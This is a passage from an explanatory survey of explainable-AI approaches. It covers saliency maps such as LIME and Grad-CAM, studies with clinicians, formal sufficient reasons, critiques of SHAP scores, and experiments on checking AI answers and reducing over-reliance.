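The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies closer to the original photograph $x$. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight, to keep the explanation short. If hiding the tower typically lowers the probability by 60 percentage points and hiding a patch of sky lowers it by 2, their weights will be about 0.60 and 0.02. The display then shows the patches with the largest positive weights.

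LIME works with any classifier, even one whose inner workings are secret, while Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal values. Grad-CAM is much faster, since it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network. LIME also can't express a reason that isn't tied to part of the image, such as a sepia tone that leads a model to label photographs "retro". Grad-CAM measures the effect of slightly strengthening a pattern, while LIME measures the effect of hiding a whole patch, so they can highlight different parts of the same photograph without either being wrong.

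### The husky and wolf experiment

In the best-known demonstration of this view, from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

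Twenty-seven people saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow. Three judges read the answers to decide who had identified the snow or background as a possible cue.

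| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but all 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with the idea that a model can pick up a misleading pattern. The result is therefore good evidence that highlights help people with that training find faults, but weak evidence about ordinary users. No control group saw the photographs twice without explanations. Nearly half the students had already mentioned snow the first time, and some of the others might have noticed it on a second look. The fault was also easy to show in a picture, because snow fills a clear region and plainly isn't part of a wolf.

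Ribeiro and colleagues did test people without technical training, but on text. Online workers compared explanations from two versions of the atheism classifier and picked the one they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although the better version had the lower score on the original test data (88.6% against 94.0%). In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking irrelevant words for removal, each spending under four minutes a round. These results strongly support highlights on text. But a reader who sees a highlighted word such as "Posting" knows exactly what the model responded to, whereas a highlighted patch of an image could matter for its colour, texture or the object in it.

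Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a sharper, pixel-level one, in two experiments with online workers. In the first, 43 people saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and were asked which object it was for. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 44% for the sharper map alone and 50% expected from guessing.

In the second, 54 people compared maps from two classifiers, one more accurate than the other, on photographs that both had labelled correctly. They rated which classifier seemed more reliable, on a scale where +1 meant the more accurate one was slightly more reliable and +2 meant it was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the sharper map alone. Since the labels were identical, people must have based their ratings on the maps. But they may just have preferred the classifier with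 the more recognisable maps, and choosing the better of two models is a different task from deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

### Studies with dermatologists and sonographers

Highlights should be most useful to professionals, who know a great deal about which inputs ought to matter. But even for them, an ordinary heat map shows where the model's evidence lies without showing why it counts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) calls this an interpretability gap. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it, but the model may have responded to a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

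Chanda and colleagues responded with a classifier that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. Fourteen dermatologists marked features such as thick branched lines or black dots near the edge on 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The model learned to predict these features, and was penalised in training when its Grad-CAM maps did not overlap with the dermatologists' markings. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The display lists the features, outlines where they are, and shows how strong the evidence is. It uses outlines because dermatologists advising the team complained that a rainbow-coloured heat map hid the mole.

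Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, later tested an improved version while tracking dermatologists' eye movements. In a third study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of explanation. They asked nine sonographers and a junior doctor in obstetrics to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model estimated age by comparing parts of the image with parts of its training images. It displayed those training images, called *prototypes*, with heat maps over the matching regions.

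In all three studies, the same people judged the same images first with the model's answer alone and later with the explanation added. The melanoma studies measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles.

| | Chanda and colleagues, 2023 | Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Nicolson and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 clinicians | 76 dermatologists | 10 clinicians |
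| Without AI | 66.2% correct | not tested | 23.5 days' error |
| With the model's answer | 72.3% | 79.9% | 15.7 days |
| With answer and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% | 14.3 days |
| Was the last step significant? | no | yes | no |
| Confidence in own answer, last step | up 12% | not measured | up slightly |
| Trust in the model, last step | up 18% | not measured | no significant change |

In the 2023 study, nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the model's answer. Adding explanations then raised trust and confidence considerably but barely changed accuracy, a pattern that Müller's review of 68 studies also reports for saliency maps. The model gave the same diagnoses in both rounds, so it was no more trustworthy in the second. Trust also didn't depend on the strength of the evidence. It averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the display showed strong evidence for at least one feature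 and 6.96 when it didn't. Clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses 63% of the time before the explanations and 67.9% after. This rise was not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with an increase of about 11 points.

The 2025 melanoma study is the best evidence here that explanations improve professionals' decisions. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the new display worked better because it showed only the explanation the model was most confident in, while the earlier one could show several. The classifier was also more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for each image. But the gain was small, at 2.8 percentage points. Each person judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, so one more correct answer adds 6.25 points, and the average dermatologist gained less than half a correct answer. Of the 76 participants, 34 improved, 20 got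 worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who took part on site, the gain was similar (84.0% to 86.3%) but not statistically significant.

All the dermatologists also saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may have helped. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the study had no comparison group that saw the classifier's answers without explanations both times. Some of the gain may also have come from agreeing with the classifier more often. In the cases with reported eye movements, dermatologists agreed with it 644 times out of 753 without explanations and 658 times with them. The classifier had scored 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, higher than the dermatologists' average, so accepting its answers more often would tend to improve their accuracy.

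Eye tracking showed that dermatologists studied an image for longer when they disagreed with the model. With explanations, their gaze came to rest 22.7 times per image when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, the figures were 19.6 and 14.2. These counts don't measure whether the dermatologists understood the explanations or whether the extra looks were useful.

Neither melanoma study isolates the effect of highlighting. Both compared a diagnosis alone with one accompanied by outlines and named features, and the 2023 explanations also included labels for the strength of the evidence. The names may account for most of any effect, since they were included to supply information that highlighting leaves out.

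### When a highlight looks wrong

The averages in the ultrasound study hide large differences between people. With explanations, four of the ten participants got worse, and the change in error ranged from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6. The model was far more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 9.4 days, so the effect of the explanations probably depended mostly on whether they moved people towards its estimates or away from them. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who told Nicolson and colleagues that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

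Several others found the explanations confusing or unrelated to the image, even though Nicolson and colleagues had provided written instructions and demonstration videos. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, and sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, not by comparing its appearance with other images. This counts against the claim that people need no training to read a picture. One participant wanted no explanation if the model had been proven accurate, which is close to the view that a reliable score is enough.

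Professionals in other studies also often disagree with highlights. Radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heat map 45.8% of the time and fully agreed with it only 22.2% of the time, according to *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*. Such disagreement is supposed to protect users from a bad model, but it can also lead them to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the model correctly called malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the model had focused on the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of benign. This was one of a few controversial cases chosen for discussion, and the readers might have ignored the model even without a heat map.

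A highlight in the wrong place is also weak evidence that the model used the wrong information. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline of the abnormality for 57.5% of findings with one model and 38.1% with another. When radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their mark fell inside the outline for 88.8%. Nicolson and colleagues also cite work showing that many saliency methods produce maps that don't depend on the model they are meant to explain. A doctor who sees a highlight beside a tumour therefore can't tell whether the model overlooked the tumour or the map is inaccurate.

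## The view that explanations need mathematical guarantees

A doctor who doubts a heat map has little to check, because a highlighted region isn't a definite claim about the model. The sentence "a high income and a clean credit record are enough for approval" is a definite claim about a lending model, and it is false if the model would refuse even one applicant with both. If a computer can show that no such applicant is possible, anyone can rely on the claim.

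João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Adnan Darwiche and other specialists in automated reasoning want explanations of this second kind, especially where the stakes are high. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that when a model's decisions affect people, its explanations should have the strongest guarantees of rigour, and that the most popular methods have none. A patient or borrower can form a false belief about the model and be unable to detect the error from what is on the screen. For instance, the sampling tool Anchors produces rules that look like the sentence about income and credit, but most of the rules researchers have checked on neural networks were false.

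These critics also don't accept that a simple model is its own explanation. A decision tree's answer can be explained by showing the user the path of questions that led to it, but Marques-Silva points out in his survey of the field that this path can include any number of conditions that make no difference to the answer.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output, answers the question "why this output?". A contrastive reason, a minimal set of features that can flip the output, answers "why not some other output?". With $f$ as the model and $x$ as the applicant's input, as before, a set $S$ can flip the output when

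$$f(z_S; x_{\bar{S}}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for at least one possible input } z,$$

where the features in $S$ take their values from $z$ and all the others keep the applicant's. According to Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, two groups arrived at equivalent definitions of a sufficient reason independently, in 2018 and 2019.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, since otherwise one could change the output without changing the features that are supposed to guarantee it. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every contrastive reason, and vice versa, so a complete list of one kind is enough to work out the other. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one reason of either kind, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

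The simplest way to find a sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, which determines the output. It then frees the features one at a time, fixing a feature again only if freeing it would allow the output to change. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed when many others were fixed is still needed when fewer are.

The question at each step goes to a *solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The formula combines the model, the facts still fixed and the requirement that the output be different. If the solver finds such values, they give an input that disproves the claim. If it proves that none exist, the claim holds for every possible input.

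### One approved loan, explained three ways

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no past default or a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets the loan. The deletion algorithm runs as follows:

| Facts fixed at the start of the step | Fact set free | Can the output change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no default, guarantor | Income | Yes, if income is low | Keep income |
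| Income, no default, guarantor | No default | No | Drop it |
| Income, guarantor | Guarantor | Yes, with a default and no guarantor | Keep the guarantor |

The result is {income, guarantor}. If the algorithm had tried removing "guarantor" before "no default", it would have ended with {income, no default}, the only other sufficient reason. The contrastive reasons are {income} and {no default, guarantor}.

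The Shapley values start from the approval rate when all eight combinations of facts are equally common, which is 3/8. Income comes first in a third of the possible orders, and fixing it then raises the rate from 3/8 to 3/4. In all the other orders, fixing it raises the rate from 1/2 to 1. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{24}$$

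The clean record helps only if it comes first (a third of the orders, from 3/8 to 1/2) or immediately after income (a sixth of the orders, from 3/4 to 1):

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

The guarantor also gets 1/12. Together with the baseline of 3/8, the three values add up to 1, or certain approval.

The Shapley values show at a glance that income counted most, but they don't show that the clean record and the guarantor can stand in for each other. Losing both would turn a certain approval into a certain refusal, as the contrastive reason {no default, guarantor} shows. Because each has a Shapley value of only 1/12, both look dispensable, and a reader who adds the two values might expect losing both to make little difference.

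A single sufficient reason is true but easy to misread. Someone who learns that a high income and a clean record were enough may conclude that a default would have led to rejection, although the application would still have been approved because of the guarantor. The complete list of reasons corrects this by showing that income is in both reasons and each of the other facts is in only one, but the list can become enormous in a larger model. None of the three accounts shows whether a bank ought to lend on these terms, because even a proof establishes only what the model does.

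### How SHAP scores can mislead

The critics mainly target SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a hypothetical college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban ones, and 0 for everyone else. An honours student in the sciences from an urban household therefore gets a prediction of 1. Honours status alone determines this prediction, and it is both the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive one.

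Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, calculate the exact Shapley values for this student, assuming all combinations of features are equally common. Honours status gets 0, the urban household 0.083 and the field of study −0.5. A reader would conclude that honours status had no effect on the prediction, although it alone determined the result.

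Honours status scores zero because its effects on the average prediction cancel out. Fixing it first lowers the average from 17/12 to 1, while fixing it after the field of study raises the average from 1/2 to 1. Marques-Silva and Huang chose the model's outputs so that these falls and rises would balance exactly over all the orders in which features can be fixed. The field of study gets a large negative score because the model predicts that science students without honours will do nothing, which has no bearing on a student with honours.

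The problem also arises without contrived outputs. Létoffé and colleagues describe models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly and whose only relevant feature scores 0. Irrelevant features can also get a nonzero score in ordinary models. In the earlier loan example, the refused applicant had debts and no guarantor, and their high income got a Shapley value of +5/24 although it was irrelevant to the refusal.

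Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, not Shapley's way of dividing it. SHAP uses the model's average output once the features in $S$ are fixed. Their corrected scores, which they first proposed in 2024, keep Shapley's formula but replace the average with a yes-or-no test:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ fixes the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

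A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Honours status gets 1 and the other two features get 0. For the approved loan, the corrected scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the clean record and the guarantor. The order is the same as before, so a user would hardly notice the correction.

The 2026 paper compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. It measures how closely the two tools' rankings of the top five features agree, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first few places. When SHAP's features are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, average agreement ranges from 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which fits several of the datasets with more features but is too strong for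 those with few. NuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit image and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on most of the small datasets.

These figures show that the tools disagree, but not that nuSHAP's ranking is more useful to anyone. nuSHAP's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs when it tests whether a set of features is sufficient. If no other input in the sample shares an applicant's exact age and income, those two features count as sufficient by default.

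### Replies in defence of attribution

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva report the most natural objection, which is that Shapley values and relevance may measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. They answer that they can't think of a meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead someone making a decision. They also quote an influential early paper on the method, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

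SHAP does meet that guarantee in one sense, because a feature that never changes the model's output, for any input, scores 0. The guarantee doesn't apply to field of study, which does change the output for students without honours. The disagreement is over whether "influence on the prediction" refers to this student or to all the students the model might be used on. The zero for honours status is harder to defend, since many users will take it to mean that the feature didn't matter, and SHAP doesn't guarantee that a feature scoring 0 is irrelevant.

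Defenders can also point to the sign of a score. The refused applicant's +5/24 correctly shows that a high income counts in favour of approval. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a preliminary report, Marques-Silva and Huang reject this kind of argument because an irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the output. But if the refused applicant clears their debts, the model will approve the loan, and only because their income is high. The applicant might well want to know this. The positive score reflects it, but it is lost in the corrected scores, which are 0 for income and 1/2 each for the debts and the missing guarantor.

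Another possible defence is that SHAP needs a better definition of a missing feature. Instead of averaging over every value, SHAP can replace the values of missing features with those of a reference applicant, known as a baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such variants aren't interchangeable, because each builds in assumptions about the data and the purpose of the explanation. Tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point, and switching the baseline from the mean to the median or zero can fundamentally change the scores.

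*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) raises a further problem with baselines. If the applicant's income is high and the reference income is low, the method never runs the model on a medium income. Changing how the model treats medium incomes could therefore change its sufficient reasons without changing any score, so baseline scores cannot provide a guarantee that covers all inputs. They may still suit someone who only wants to know how an applicant differs from a typical one.

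Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who cite the tool's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and want the most important of those discoveries reassessed. They are right about popularity, but their counterexamples only show that SHAP can mislead and don't establish how often it does so with models people use.

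The criticism had a mixed reception at first. NeurIPS, the conference that had published SHAP, rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Huang and Marques-Silva disclose the rejection and recommend that people read the public reviews. Later papers in the series appeared in *Communications of the ACM* and at the AAAI conference.

### The cost of a proof

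How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the type of model. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, sorts the main types roughly as follows:

| Type of model | Finding one sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, models whose output only rises (or only falls) with each feature | Fast even in the worst case |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | Hard in the worst case, usually fast in practice |
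| Neural networks, Bayesian networks | Hard in theory and in practice |

The deletion algorithm guarantees only that no feature can be dropped from the set it returns. A completely different set might be much smaller, and finding the smallest is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder still for neural networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the smallest set. As a loose guide, for an image of 10,000 pixels, no fast method could guarantee a set less than about 100 times the size of the smallest.

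The corrected Shapley scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classifiers. Any score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would reveal whether the feature is relevant, so computing the score must be at least as hard.

This is a serious weakness, because neural networks are the models whose behaviour most needs explaining. The first experiments with full sufficient reasons for neural networks date from 2019, and *Trustable Explainable AI* reports no observable improvement since. Researchers have instead limited the range of inputs that the guarantee covers. A *distance-restricted* reason has to fix the output only for inputs close to the original:

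$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Existing tools for testing whether small disturbances can fool a network can check this condition, and the method works on much larger networks. But a narrower range of changes also means a narrower guarantee. If the set consists of the pixels of a lighthouse, the proof shows that slight changes to the sky and rocks can't alter the label, but it doesn't cover replacing the rocks with a lawn.

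Bassan, Eliav and Gur take another route and train the network to give a reason along with its answer. The network marks the features it considers sufficient, and a second pass tests whether the answer survives when the other features change. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \xi L_{\text{size}}$$

where the terms penalise wrong answers, reasons that fail the second pass, and long reasons. The resulting sets were small, and the networks produced them far more quickly than methods that search after training. However, training only makes a reason likely to be sufficient. It doesn't prove that it is, which was the point of the approach.

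The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produces it. Marques-Silva notes that researchers have found bugs in publicly available logic-based tools, and that early work on certifying such tools covered only one simple family of models.

### Reasons that are too long

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an extreme example of how long a strict sufficient reason can be. A model with 1,000 yes-or-no features gives 1,000 points for the first and 1 point for each of the others, and outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an input with every feature present, each sufficient reason consists of the first feature and any 250 of the rest. Few people could use a list of 251 features, and there are astronomically many such lists.

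If the other 999 features are decided by coin flips, however, the first feature alone leads to a yes with a probability above 0.999999. The softer, *probabilistic* kind of sufficient reason requires only

$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta$$

and with $\delta$ set at 0.999999, the list shrinks from 251 features to one. For the approved loan, income alone qualifies at 75%, but at 95% one needs two facts again.

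Shorter reasons are often harder to find. When a reason only has to hold with a probability below 100%, removing a feature from a set can make the set more likely to fix the output, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal set. Finding a minimal set becomes NP-hard even for decision trees. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that, for linear models, the shortest reasons are quick to compute if the required probability has a small tolerance. They argue that a bank's customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. Bassan and colleagues found that probabilistic reasons can be easier to compute for a model's overall behaviour than for a single decision, but an explanation of overall behaviour is little help to an applicant who wants to know about their own loan.

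A basic sufficient reason can also be hard to interpret because it fixes numeric features at exact values. If it fixes an applicant's income at $52,300, it guarantees nothing about the output at $52,400. *Inflated* explanations widen each value to a range that still guarantees the output, and Marques-Silva notes in a survey that this doesn't put the computation in a harder complexity class.

### Inputs that could never occur

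The coin flips in these examples are unrealistic, and so is the demand that a reason hold for every combination of features, because a solver will then consider impossible cases, such as a husband who has never married. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, exclude such cases with rules extracted from the data, such as "if the relationship is *husband*, the status is *married*". If $\varphi(z)$ means that input $z$ obeys all the rules, a sufficient reason has to fix the output only for inputs that satisfy $\varphi$, and a contrastive reason has to change the output with an input that satisfies $\varphi$.

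One of their examples concerns a separated man who lives outside a family and whose predicted income is below $50,000. The model predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Without the rules, his marital status alone is a contrastive reason, since changing it to "married" flips the prediction. But the data contain no married men who live outside a family, so a realistic change must also alter his relationship, which adds a second feature to the contrastive reason. The rules also reduce the sufficient reason from three features to two, because his sex and relationship already imply that he isn't married.

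Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, background knowledge can shorten sufficient reasons and lengthen contrastive ones. For a small neural network trained on a lending dataset, it cut the shortest sufficient reasons from an average of 4.4 features to 2.5 and lengthened the shortest contrastive reasons from 1.4 to 1.9. The contrastive result matters more to a refused applicant, who might get advice that nobody could follow if the explanation ignored background knowledge.

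The guarantee then depends on the rules being correct. They were over 99% accurate on average on data held back from the extraction, so an unusual applicant could still be an exception. Yu and colleagues' software can list the rules behind a particular explanation, which lets a user reject a bad rule but also gives them more to read.

The same rules change the verdict on the popular tools. Yu and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP scored as supporting a decision, and those that Anchors selected, were enough to fix it. Across three types of model, the share that passed was:

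| | Every combination of features allowed | Only combinations that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6–38% | 31–61% |
| SHAP | 49–73% | 92–95% |
| Anchors | 7–24% | 70–74% |

Many of the apparent falsehoods therefore depended on people who don't exist. SHAP did surprisingly well, and its supporting features were usually enough to secure the decision. But a longer list of features passes this test more easily, and most of the sets that passed contained far more features than necessary.

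## The view that users need ways to check an answer

A fourth view is that people who must accept or reject an answer need a way to check it, and that an explanation helps them only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. Even a proof establishes only what a lending model will do, while a loan officer has to judge whether the applicant will repay. Similarly, a perfectly faithful heat map can show that a classifier relied on a lump in a scan, but not that the lump is malignant.

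### What makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the idea with a maze. Someone has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers yes. Given only this answer, they can either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take exponentially long, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

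If people can check every answer, even a poor AI is useful. They accept its right answers and solve the other cases themselves. If the AI is right with probability $a$, and the person is right with probability $h$ on the cases it gets wrong, their joint accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, and together they are right 82% of the time. In the earlier example, where the model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the person gets 70, perfect checking would raise the total to 94, compared with at most 85 with calibrated confidence scores. The figure of 94 assumes that the person is still right on 70% of the cases the model gets wrong.

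Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted biography, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user can confirm very little, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Feature attributions are usually like the film review example. A model's reasons can look plausible when its answer is wrong and odd when it is right, and a user who correctly distrusts the reasons still has to solve the problem from scratch.

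Fok and Weld compared 29 published results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, and in each of those five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's advice and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, and they acknowledge that checkability is a matter of degree. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, for example, they classed a fixed rationale as uncheckable and an interactive one as checkable.

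Fok and Weld's argument implies that an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to be faithful, which defenders of formal methods would dislike. If an AI guesses that a maze has a solution and only then finds a route to justify its guess, a user can check the answer just as well as if the AI had found the route first. Fok and Weld accept that faithfulness matters for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model or learning its limits over time.

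Some decisions can't be checked when people have to make them. Nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also want verification in place of after-the-fact explanations, but they want qualified experts to do it, by testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. For the user, this comes close to the view that a reliable score is enough, since someone else has done the checking.

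### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. Accepting costs no effort but brings some errors. In a simple version of this account, a right answer is worth $B$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and checking (including any correction) costs effort worth $c$ and always leads to the right answer. Accepting then earns $aB$ on average and checking earns $B - c$, so checking pays when

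$$c < (1-a)B$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time and the reward is 50 cents, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort, but only 0.2 cents if the reward is 1 cent. An explanation can change the user's choice only if it lowers $c$, the effort of checking. It can't lower $c$ much if the task is already easy or if the explanation is as hard to follow as the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly in 80% of cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a highlighted route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also expected a reduction on the 25 by 25 mazes, so the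 account didn't correctly predict how large a maze had to be for the route to help.

Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted route but didn't reduce over-reliance at any maze size, presumably because following them takes about as much work as solving the maze. In a further test on the largest mazes, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of over-reliance may well be above zero.

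People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These experiments make a good case that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but mazes are an unusually favourable test. The explanations always revealed the error, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real ones often don't. A program that can colour a route blue where it breaks the rules could also reject the route and look for another. Explanations are most valuable where a person can recognise a mistake that the software can't, and the mazes don't test that. Vasconcelos also conceded in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023)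 that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder for users to accept an answer uncritically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each suggested substitute.

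Two ordinary designs showed this information immediately, and one added a warning when the AI's confidence was low. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing it. The table combines the designs of each type and covers only the meals on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
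| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap overall | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance on the first choice, but the small drop for the whole swap was not statistically significant. When the AI gave wrong advice, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all meals, whether the advice was right or wrong, accuracy was about the same with the forcing designs (33%) as with the ordinary ones (35%).

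Buçinca and colleagues also report, on fairly weak evidence, that people liked the more effective designs less. The claim rests mainly on a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. Average ratings for "I would like to use this system frequently" did not differ significantly (3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without), although people found the forcing designs more complex. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy demanding mental work made significantly more of the best swaps with forcing (11%) than without it (2%). The improvement among the rest was too small to be conclusive.

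### Evidence for and against several answers

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that a forcing design still ends with the machine giving reasons for its own answer. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Miller likens ordinary explainable AI to Bluster, and thinks a forcing design only delays the same behaviour. He wants software that works like Prudence, an approach he calls *evaluative AI* or hypothesis-driven support.

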